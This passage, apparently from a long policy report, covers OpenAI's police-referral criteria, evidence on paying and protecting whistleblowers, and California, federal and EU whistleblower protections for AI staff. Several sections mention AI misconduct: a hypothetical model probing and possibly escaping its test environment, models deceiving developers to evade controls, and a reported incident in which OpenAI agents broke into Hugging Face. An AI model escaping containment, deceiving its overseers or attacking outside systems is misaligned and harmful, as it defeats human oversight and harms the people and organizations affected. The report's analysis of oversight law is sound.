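OpenAI could produce the first row now. The review that Solomon asked for would compare the old and new criteria directly, because it applies the new ones to accounts that staff had already judged under the old ones. The second row requires the police to report back. They would need a category for threats that were credible but led to no charge, and a record of innocent people who were searched, detained or hurt.

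Missed cases are harder to count. OpenAI could publish how many of the people it flagged but did not refer to police were later charged with a violent crime. Such crimes are rare, and the company won't learn of them all, so outside experts should also judge a random sample of the cases reviewers chose not to refer. Canada's AI Safety Institute might be able to do this. It had access to OpenAI's protocols by April 2026 and was preparing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW (2026).

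OpenAI already publishes figures on the requests it receives from governments. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for content from users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62. It could publish figures on its referrals to police in the same way, showing how many accounts staff investigated and how many they reported.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with "relevant data" that it has not specified. The report will cover July to December 2026, when the looser criteria were already in force. Unless OpenAI adds figures from before the change, readers still won't be able to compare the two periods.

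## Paying and protecting whistleblowers in finance and health care

OpenAI risked little by reporting a ChatGPT user to the police, but a whistleblower, someone who reports an employer's wrongdoing, may lose a job or a career. Lawmakers have tried to protect whistleblowers and, in the United States, to pay them. Much of the evidence on these efforts comes from finance and health care.

### When reporting pays

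Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models the decision for staff of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). An employee who sees a violation can stay silent, and then gains and loses nothing. Reporting has a personal cost c, whatever happens next. If managers uphold the report, the employee gains a benefit B. If they reject it, the employee suffers a punishment P. When the chance that managers uphold the report is p, the expected payoff from reporting is

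p × (B − c) + (1 − p) × (−P − c)

and it is positive only if

p > (P + c) / (B + P)

Suppose B is 10, P is 20 and c is 2. The employee should report only if the chance of success is above 22/30, or 73%. If a law cuts the punishment to 2, the threshold drops to 4/12, or 33%. Without that protection, a reward would have to raise B from 10 to 46 to have the same effect. Even if an easy online form reduced c to zero, the threshold would fall only to 67%. An employee who is certain of the facts, but whose managers uphold only half of all true reports, would report at the 33% threshold but not at the 73% one.

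### How often employers retaliate

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of them, depending on how unclear cases are counted. At least 20% of the whistleblowers unjustly lost their jobs, and at least 13% received death threats. Before reporting, at least 43% feared retaliation and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. At least 87% had a moral motive, though at least a third also had a grudge.

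These were famous cases in which the whistleblower eventually succeeded, so the sample leaves out people whose reports failed and people who never reported. Fear probably matters more than the 43% suggests, because anyone it kept from reporting is missing from the sample. Using famous cases could also distort the retaliation rate in either direction, since a dramatic firing makes news but publicity can also protect someone. The cases provide little evidence about whether paying people encourages them to report, because only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them, though financial motives appeared in 27% of cases.

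A larger study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), covers 5,138 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets private people sue companies for defrauding the government. A whistleblower who wins keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. More than half of the suits were about health care. The study also examines the complaints of 897 employees who had raised the problem inside the company before suing. Of these employees, 60% said the company had ignored them, and 6% said it had opened an investigation. Companies fired 37% of them and did not retaliate against about 20%.

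People who sue have a reason to describe their employers harshly, and employees whose companies fixed the problem had nothing to sue about. So the figures show what happens when internal reporting fails, but not how often it fails.

Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age and position. In later years, the whistleblowers' income was $5,500 to $6,500 (7% to 9%) a year lower. The researchers used the typical income in each person's neighborhood in place of actual pay, which may well understate the loss because people who take a pay cut often stay in the same house.

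The researchers compared this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000. A suit had an 18.5% chance of settling, the average settlement was $3.8 million, and the whistleblower kept about a fifth. They concluded that the reward seems to offset the cost. But more than four in five suits pay nothing, and successful whistleblowers waited an average of four years for their money. Losing $6,500 a year for 20 years comes to $130,000, and the average whistleblower in a smaller sample also spent about a year between jobs. On these figures, whistleblowers who sue roughly break even on average, but most end up poorer.

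### What protection from retaliation achieves

American employers can normally dismiss a worker for any reason. From the 1970s on, state courts adopted an exception that came to forbid firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. Fifteen states had the exception by 1980 and 42 by 1990. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) used these differences in timing to compare states that had adopted the exception with states that had not. Rates of workplace injury and illness fell by 11% to 13%, beginning the year after adoption.

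Protection should make workers more willing to report their injuries, which would raise the recorded rate, so the fall is more convincing. It's harder to say how much whistleblowing contributed to the fall, because the exception also covered injury claims.

State statutes had weaker and less consistent effects than the courts' exception. The exception let a fired worker sue for punitive damages, which can be large, while many statutes carried much smaller penalties. Injuries fell more in states whose statutes had heavier penalties. The federal workplace safety law gives workers a right to complain but imposes no fine on an employer who punishes them for it. An employer who expects to pay little for firing a whistleblower can treat the payment as a cost of keeping the problem quiet.

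Governments can also reduce the harm that retaliation does to whistleblowers without identifying them. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which mean that workers lose less income if they lose their jobs. After these increases, workers sent regulators more safety complaints, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was strongest at firms where retaliation was more likely. The rise in violations suggests that the extra complaints were not mostly baseless.

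### Why colleagues stay silent

Senior doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England raised the alarm about deaths of newborn babies. Executives sent them to mediation with the nurse they had reported and made them apologize to her in writing. Ercole cites this and other NHS cases to argue that three decades of legal protection have not solved the problem, because the protection goes to the wrong people. Managers often decide whether to believe a report based on whether colleagues support it, and colleagues have their own reasons to keep quiet.

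A nurse who confirms that a ward is unsafe has to give evidence, and investigators may then ask why the nurse worked there for years without objecting. Silence doesn't invite that question. Backing a report that managers then reject is also worse than having said nothing. In Ercole's model, a colleague backs a report only if the violation is more serious than

(k + h + D × s / (1 − s)) / b

where k is the effort of giving evidence and h is the harm from exposing one's own conduct. D is how much better off the colleague is by staying silent if managers reject the report. The share of colleagues who must back the report before managers uphold it is s, and b is the credit, per unit of seriousness, for having backed a report that managers uphold. The fraction s / (1 − s) comes from uncertainty about other people. A colleague who is undecided has no idea how many others will speak up and considers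 every level of support equally likely, so the chance of reaching the required share is 1 − s.

With k = 1, h = 4, D = 3 and b = 1, if managers need half of the colleagues to speak up before they act, each colleague speaks up only about violations more serious than 8. If managers need three quarters, the threshold rises to 14. Managers who require more corroboration therefore make each witness less willing to provide it.

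This formula doesn't include the whistleblower's punishment. In the model, protecting the whistleblower increases the number of reports but not the number that managers uphold. Ercole therefore recommends judging a policy by the number of reports upheld.

That result depends on the assumption that colleagues deciding whether to speak up ignore what may happen to the whistleblower. Ercole acknowledges that in practice they learn from how managers treated earlier whistleblowers. The model's numbers are illustrative, because nobody has the data to estimate them for real hospitals. The fall in workplace injuries shows that protection can work, perhaps because an inspector can see a missing guard on a machine without a coworker's testimony. A failed safety test at an AI company is probably closer to the hospital case, since an outsider would need staff to explain what the test meant and who had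 seen the results.

Turnover among managers can make matters worse. A new manager may inherit a file of old reports marked "unsubstantiated", with no record of whether anyone investigated them. Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that 80% or only 30% of the staff's reports are genuine, and believes that half of all reports are properly investigated. Each "unsubstantiated" entry multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% figure by (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.71. After five entries, the manager gives that figure only a 15% chance of being right, even if nobody investigated any of the five reports.

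Ercole proposes publishing each hospital organization's reports together with what later happened to patients, so that people would eventually find out if a warning was wrongly rejected. Another proposal is an amnesty for colleagues who back a report, modeled on the immunity that competition authorities give to the first cartel member to confess to price-fixing. In the example, an amnesty removes h and lowers the threshold from 8 to 4. The NHS has tried neither proposal. An amnesty could let staff escape blame for their own serious failings by backing someone else's report.

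### How the SEC pays for tips

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays people whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The award for each case is 10% to 30% of the money collected, split among the whistleblowers if there are several. Awards come from a fund paid into by companies and people who broke the law. Whistleblowers can report anonymously through a lawyer, but they must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them.

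The latest annual figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025. The previous year's award figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | about 25,000 | about 27,000 |
| Tips from the same two people | over 14,000 | about 12,000 |
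| Tips from everyone else | under 11,000 | about 15,000 |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |
| Total awards | over $255 million | over $60 million |

Total tips rose by only 8%, but tips from people other than the two prolific senders rose by more than a third. Meanwhile, the SEC's workforce shrank by 17% in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026).

SEC staff read the tips, pass promising ones to investigators and close or refer the rest. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 estimate that only 30 to 50 people sort them. If that is still right, each person handles 540 to 900 tips a year on average, or two to four a working day. Staff can probably close most of the two prolific senders' tips quickly, but a complicated accounting fraud could easily take days to understand.

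A year's awards don't show what share of that year's tips were true. Most awards are for tips from earlier years, and a true tip earns nothing if the SEC already knew about the problem, chose not to pursue it or collected too little. The SEC doesn't report how many tips turned out to be false.

Whistleblowers don't apply for an award when they submit a tip. They apply later, after a case ends in large enough sanctions and the SEC posts a notice. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. This penalty protects the staff who review award claims, but it does little for those who sort tips, because it doesn't affect someone who sends thousands of tips and never applies for an award.

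The SEC normally pays the full 30% when that would come to $5 million or less. For larger awards, it considers how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped investigators. It pays less to people who took part in the wrongdoing, and in fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards because the whistleblowers had waited too long to report. Penalizing delay helps the SEC stop frauds sooner, but it may push people to report before they have enough evidence to make a tip easy to check.

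Payments have been uneven since. The SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people for the year, by the outlet's later count. Someone deciding whether to risk a career can't easily predict B.

### How large a reward should be

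*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models an employer who may break the law and an employee who may report it, truthfully or falsely. An employee who reports truthfully suffers a personal loss, so the reward has to grow with that loss to keep reports coming and deter the employer. If an engineer would lose $500,000 by reporting and has a 10% chance of success, the reward must be at least $5 million. If the reward is 20% of the fine, the engineer will not report an offense that carries a fine below $25 million.

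Givati finds that the best reward rises with how much the whistleblower stands to lose, but only up to a point. When the loss would be very large, Givati finds it better to offer nothing and accept that the employer will break the law, because rewards would do more harm to whistleblowers than their reports would prevent. Beri and Baker cite the first finding to argue that staff of AI companies, who often give up lucrative careers by speaking out, may need rewards of more than 10% to 30%. The second finding is a reason to reduce retaliation before raising rewards.

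A later article, *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017), argues that minor offenses may need larger rewards than serious ones, because the law often sets low fines for minor offenses and only a high chance of getting caught will deter them. Givati also points out that the SEC's and the tax authority's rules for setting awards ignore all three factors that matter in the model: the violator's gain relative to the sanction, the whistleblower's personal cost, and the chance that a report succeeds. Two people who provide the same information may receive the same award even if one is about to retire and reporting will end the other's career in the industry.

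People also report for reasons other than money. A 2009 model by the economists Heyes and Kapur leaves out rewards and considers three motives: a clear conscience, the public good, and a wish to punish the employer. They found that the best policy depends on the motive. Someone who wants a clear conscience may report even to an agency that rarely acts. Someone who wants to stop the harm has little reason to take the risk unless the agency will act. Someone who wants revenge is more willing to report when fines are larger, so raising fines could attract reports with weaker evidence.

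Beri and Baker found that people's motives for reporting were mostly moral, and that many doubted anyone would act on their reports. Such people may be more likely to report to an agency that visibly follows up on tips than to one that pays well but seldom responds. Paying them might also weaken their moral motive. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found conflicting evidence of this effect, but also found that rewards make people more likely to report.

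### Whether rewards bring false reports

Critics of rewards say that they encourage people to invent or exaggerate wrongdoing. Beri and Baker reply that for companies' compliance, the number of false tips matters less than their chance of succeeding. A simplified version of Givati's argument makes the reply precise. Let t be the chance that an employer who breaks the law pays the sanction S, and f the chance that an innocent employer pays it because of a false report. The employer obeys the law if the gain from breaking it is less than

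S × (t − f)

If the sanction is $10 million, and employers have a 40% chance of being sanctioned when they break the law (t) and a 5% chance when they obey it (f), the law deters violations worth less than $3.5 million to the employer. If false reports succeeded more often and f rose to 20%, the law would deter only violations worth less than $2 million, because obeying it would protect an employer less. But if the agency received 10,000 more false tips and rejected them all, neither f nor deterrence would change.

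This reply assumes that the agency can check the extra tips without neglecting others. Suppose the 10,000 false tips keep staff so busy that they act on only half as many true ones, so t falls from 40% to 20%. The law then deters only violations worth less than $1.5 million, even though none of the added tips succeeded. Innocent companies may also spend heavily on lawyers during investigations that find nothing. Beri and Baker recommend a larger staff than the SEC has, but their reply to the critics works only if governments follow that advice.

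Another option is to punish false reports more severely. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model rewards, penalties for fraudulent reports and courts that make mistakes. Where the risk of retaliation is severe, both rewards and penalties for lying have to be larger. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that such a program can't work if courts are too inaccurate. An honest employee who fears that a court will mistake an unproven report for a lie has to add the penalty to P, and may stay silent.

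Dey and colleagues provide the best test of what larger rewards do. They studied rulings by appeals courts in three parts of the United States, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, that increased what whistleblowers could expect to win under the False Claims Act. They compared lower courts bound by each ruling with courts elsewhere, before and after the ruling. In the affected courts, the number of suits rose by 6.9%, the share that the Justice Department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3%.

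If the extra suits had mostly been baseless, the share that settled would have fallen. Suppose a court had 100 suits before a ruling, of which 18.5 settled. Afterward it would have about 107, of which about 20.4 would settle, even if the 3% rise in the settlement rate is relative rather than in percentage points. If the original 100 settled at the same rate as before, about 27% of the extra suits settled, so they were at least as successful as the rest.

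But a settlement doesn't prove that an accusation was true, and the 1994 ruling itself probably made settlements more likely. It stopped the Justice Department from blocking deals in cases it had not joined, and gave the department a reason to join more cases to police such deals. Dey and colleagues found a smaller effect on suits that the government brought by itself, so a general change in the department's effort is a less likely explanation, but whistleblowers' own suits may still have settled differently after the ruling. All of the suits also fell under a law that already paid whistleblowers well, so the study compares large rewards with larger ones and can't show what would happen without any.

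Investigations of suits in the affected courts also took 36.5% longer. Dey and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the whistleblowers had brought better information, which gave the department more to investigate. But if investigators put in the same effort per day, handling 6.9% more suits for 36.5% longer each would increase their total workload by about 46%. The extra recoveries may easily justify this increase, since the government collected more than $6.8 billion under the law in 2025, according to the *False Claims Act 2025 Year in Review*. An agency without a larger budget would still have to drop other work.

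The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for whistleblower rewards, says there is no evidence that they lead to false reports. It argues that false reports are rare because nobody gets paid until a prosecutor has checked the information and won the case. But someone who sends a tip in the hope of an award may lose very little by doing so. The SEC's average award in fiscal 2025 was about $1.25 million, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an award that size is worth about $125, more than enough to justify spending an hour on an online form.

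Suing under the False Claims Act takes much more effort than sending a tip to the SEC. The whistleblower has to file a formal complaint in court, usually with a lawyer who earns a share of any winnings and so has good reason to turn away weak cases. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in one year, according to the law firm Dorsey, while the SEC received about 27,000 tips. About 18% to 30% of the suits in Dey and colleagues' data settled, depending on the sample. The two programs cover different offenses, and neither figure exactly measures the share of reports that are true, but the lawyers clearly do a lot of the checking that SEC staff have to do themselves for tips. However, a lawyer paid this way will also refuse a true case that is too small to be worth the time.

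### Whether rewards draw reports away from employers

Companies also worry that employees will take a problem straight to the government to earn a reward when telling a manager would have fixed it. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), raising the reward for outside reports at first makes internal reports more likely, presumably because employers listen more carefully when employees could go to a regulator instead. Beyond a certain point, raising it further makes internal reports less likely, because an employee who warns the company early may prevent the crime and lose the chance of a reward. Very large rewards can reduce internal reporting to zero.

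The rewards in the study by Dey and colleagues don't seem to have been that large. After the three rulings, the share of employees who raised the matter inside the company before suing did not fall. In an earlier paper, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that employees more often skipped this step at poorly governed firms, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. The SEC doesn't require internal reporting, but it tries to preserve it by paying more to people who used their company's own channels.

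Hotlines are supposed to make internal reports easy, but few of the whistleblowers who sued had used one. Those whose hotline calls led to a fix would have had no reason to sue, and many private firms don't have a hotline. Dey and colleagues also cite a study of 250 firms by Eugene Soltes, who found obstacles to reporting at 20% of them, such as wrong phone numbers and broken websites. Some of these faults blocked every hotline report, true or false. A company could have found most of the faults by calling its own number.

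## Legal protection for staff who warn about AI

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worry staff at AI companies don't involve any illegal act. Suppose an engineer has seen logs in which a new model tested the limits of its test environment, and believes the model may escape but can't prove that it could. Running a dangerous test is usually legal, so the engineer has no violation to report.

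California, home to most of the leading AI companies, has a general whistleblower law that protects employees in every industry who tell the government or a manager about something they reasonably believe is illegal. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law doesn't cover dangers that break no law. It also doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for safety. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act does cover a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when a government employee reports it.

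### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. According to the San Francisco Public Press, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders told a Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade people to tell anyone they had signed it.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Very few people would pay that much for the right to speak, even if they were certain of a danger.

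In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to drop such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

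### Who can report, and what

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was partly a response to these complaints. Its whistleblower clauses apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two such companies, OpenAI and xAI, though that count is probably out of date. Staff at these companies can report dangers from any of their employer's general-purpose models, including smaller ones.

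California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight during internal use. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risks and requires companies to report serious incidents to the state. Employees can therefore be protected when they report conduct that used to be merely unwise but is now illegal.

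Only a "covered employee" is protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a covered employee as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and theft of a model that causes injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

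Courts may have to decide how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI suggests it could include only a few members of a safety team, or everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent model theft. An engineer who maintains the sandbox is probably covered, but one who noticed the same logs while fixing an unrelated fault may not be.

The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

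- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A model that escaped its test environment would be evading control, but the engineer would also need reason to think the escape could cause harm on that scale. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took passwords and code, and nobody died. An engineer who had predicted that attack and nothing worse would probably not have met the threshold.

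Under the statute, a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable, so a covered employee can be protected for reporting one before anyone is hurt. A comparison table in the San Francisco Public Press wrongly lists warnings before any harm occurs as unprotected.

### Belief, anonymity and speed

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. That is much less than proof, and an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected. The engineer's logs are good evidence that the model is trying to get out, but weaker evidence that it could do a billion dollars of damage. The statute doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as material, so the engineer can't tell whether a 5% chance is enough.

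The warning can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem, according to FindLaw's copy of the clauses. The list doesn't include journalists, outside researchers, or the general public, and it's unclear whether members of Congress count as a federal authority.

Developers above the $500 million revenue threshold must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and send the reporter monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. The monthly updates may help people who would otherwise stay silent because they doubt that anyone will act.

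But the timetable is too slow for some AI dangers. OpenAI's agents finished attacking Hugging Face within five days of reaching the internet. If the engineer used the anonymous channel and the company followed only the minimum schedule, the first update could arrive weeks after an escape. Warning a manager would be faster but would reveal who gave the warning.

Few people will have seen the logs, so the company can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid it to try. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee needs only "good faith" to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a hunch could therefore use the channel properly, lose anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 after being fired.

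### What happens if the company retaliates

An employee who sues must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. This helps employees because the company holds most of the records and can usually find some fault in anyone's work.

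The rule helps only if the original report qualified for protection. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Concerns like hers would seldom fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so to be protected she would probably have needed to show that she had reported a violation of some law.

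Courts can order a company to stop retaliating while a case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. In deciding whether to issue one, a judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The court can also make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

The state's own penalty is much weaker. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. A company just over the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

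A private lawsuit could cost the company far more, but lawyers disagree about what remedies SB 53 itself provides. The Institute for Law & AI expects that a whistleblower could win damages. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that the law doesn't spell out back pay or damages and permits contracts that send disputes to private arbitration. Luskin adds that fired workers in California can still sue under the state courts' exception for whistleblowers.

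SB 53 only partly addresses exit agreements like OpenAI's. A company can't use a contract to stop a covered employee from warning the attorney general, but it may still be able to pay the employee to promise not to criticize the company in public. The law's whistleblower clauses don't mention former employees, and the San Francisco Public Press notes that they don't mention the loss of shares.

### Whether the rule is too narrow

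California's lawmakers considered much broader rules than they adopted. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. A panel that Newsom then convened also recommended covering contractors and third parties. Early drafts of SB 53 were broad too, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 limited the new protection to employees in safety roles.

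Critics also object to how much harm a risk must threaten. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that a worker would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough harm. That overstates the burden, since the worker needs reasonable cause rather than proof. But a worker who has to guess how a court will apply an untested standard may well keep quiet.

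The definition also leaves out some very large harms. It might not cover a model that endangered hundreds of people in separate incidents, and it would not cover a cyberattack that a person directed a model to carry out, however large the damage.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, defends the narrower rule. Gandhi argues that if too many people have protection, more of them will use it unfairly against companies. AI companies also feared for their trade secrets and reputations. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the limit but accepts that the people responsible for handling safety incidents are likely to send better-informed reports.

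Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to restrict who can receive a warning than who can send one. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, and it exempts employees' reports to the state from public-records requests. Letting contractors report to the attorney general would put trade secrets at little more risk than letting employees do so. When higher unemployment benefits made complaining safer for workers in other industries, the extra complaints don't seem to have been mostly baseless.

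California's ability to check reports is a stronger reason for caution. Ganz and Koch, who both work on behalf of AI whistleblowers, report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert. If each warning took two weeks to investigate, one expert could handle about 25 a year. Koch's organization surveyed staff at leading AI companies, and every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

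Even an expert might be unable to do much about the engineer's warning. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Even if the report is true and the engineer is protected from being fired, no one may have clear authority to stop the test.

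A limit based on job titles is also a poor way to save investigators' time, because it excludes some people with excellent evidence and admits others with none. Asking everyone who files a report for evidence would work better.

The harm threshold excludes many warnings that are worth checking. Suppose the engineer sees a 5% chance of an escape that would cost other companies $10 million. An investigation costs $50,000 and has a 50% chance of finding the problem. Its expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $250,000, five times its cost. But the engineer couldn't use the catastrophic-risk clause, because $10 million is 1% of the $1 billion threshold.

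From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. It should give outsiders the first official evidence of how much covered employees use the state's channel, but it won't cover companies' internal channels. To learn whether the law works, outsiders would also need to know how many warnings proved correct and what happened to the people who sent them.

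### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The bill sets no minimum for deaths or financial losses. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for decades and that courts haven't required a catastrophe to meet it. Whistleblowers would need to reasonably believe the danger was real, and could report it to a manager, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress.

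The bill is also clearer than SB 53 about what a fired worker would get. The worker would first complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department didn't act in time. Remedies include getting the job back and double the lost pay, with interest. An engineer earning $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive about $1.2 million in back pay, before interest and other damages. Companies couldn't use contracts to take away these rights or force disputes into arbitration.

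Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As of April 2026, the tracking site Congress.wiki listed no progress on the bill since its introduction.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but Luskin and LegisTrack, another tracking site, describe Grassley's original bill as already covering them.

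The amendment will become law only if negotiators keep it in the final defense bill. The bill was apparently still open to changes in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to add other AI rules to it.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, is narrower. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law, and offer reinstatement and double back pay, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The summary doesn't mention dangers that break no law. The engineer would have to argue that the company had violated one of the draft's new rules, for instance by ignoring its own published safety framework.

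The draft could leave the engineer with less protection than now, although Trahan's office has promoted it as turning leading state protections into national standards. For three years, it would override state laws aimed specifically at AI development. If courts decided that these laws included SB 53's whistleblower clauses, California's safety staff would lose their right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

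In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced part of the framework as the FRONTIER Act. The section on state law in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would override state rules on outside audits, incident reporting, and what developers disclose about catastrophic risks. The section doesn't name whistleblower laws, but it could remove some of the state duties whose violation any employee can now report. Employees would then have to rely on the federal duties that replaced them.

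Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, was pressing in August for a September committee vote and, after the Hugging Face attack, for new language on containing models. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees in July.

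Any of these proposals that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Europe's reporting channel and companies' own policies

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, opened a whistleblowing channel in November 2025. People can use it to anonymously report suspected violations of the Act. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might turn to it if they can't find an expert in the United States to receive their report.

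From August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive is due to protect people who report violations of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, and any of their relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. Covering relatives could matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive also protects some people who go public, such as those with reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public.

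The directive covers only violations, but the AI Act makes violations easier to identify. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk of losing control of a model. The engineer could therefore report that the company hadn't dealt properly with the risk of an escape. If the company retaliated, someone working in Dublin or Paris could rely on the directive, but someone fired in San Francisco probably couldn't, even though the AI Office might still investigate the warning.

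Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and has published its policy on raising concerns. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations of the policy and ruled out exit agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. The second promise covers the kind of warning that Kokotajlo wanted to be free to give and that SB 53 doesn't protect.

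A company can change its own policy, though, and usually decides for itself whether it has complied. The Institute for Law & AI warns that staff may not trust a reporting channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be accused in a report.

### Where the engineer stands

New York's general whistleblower law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so an engineer there may have better protection than a colleague doing the same job in California. The table assumes the engineer has the logs but no proof.

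| Law | Does the engineer have protection? | Who can receive the warning | What it may still cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Only if the test seems to break a law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Time without pay during a lawsuit |
| SB 53's catastrophic-risk clause | Only in a safety role, and if the escape could plausibly cause catastrophic harm | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | Lost shares, private arbitration, a dispute over who is covered |
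| New York's general law | Probably | Managers, public bodies | Time without pay during a lawsuit |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act or the defense amendment, if passed | Probably | Managers, regulators, the attorney general, Congress | Months of waiting, a damaged career |
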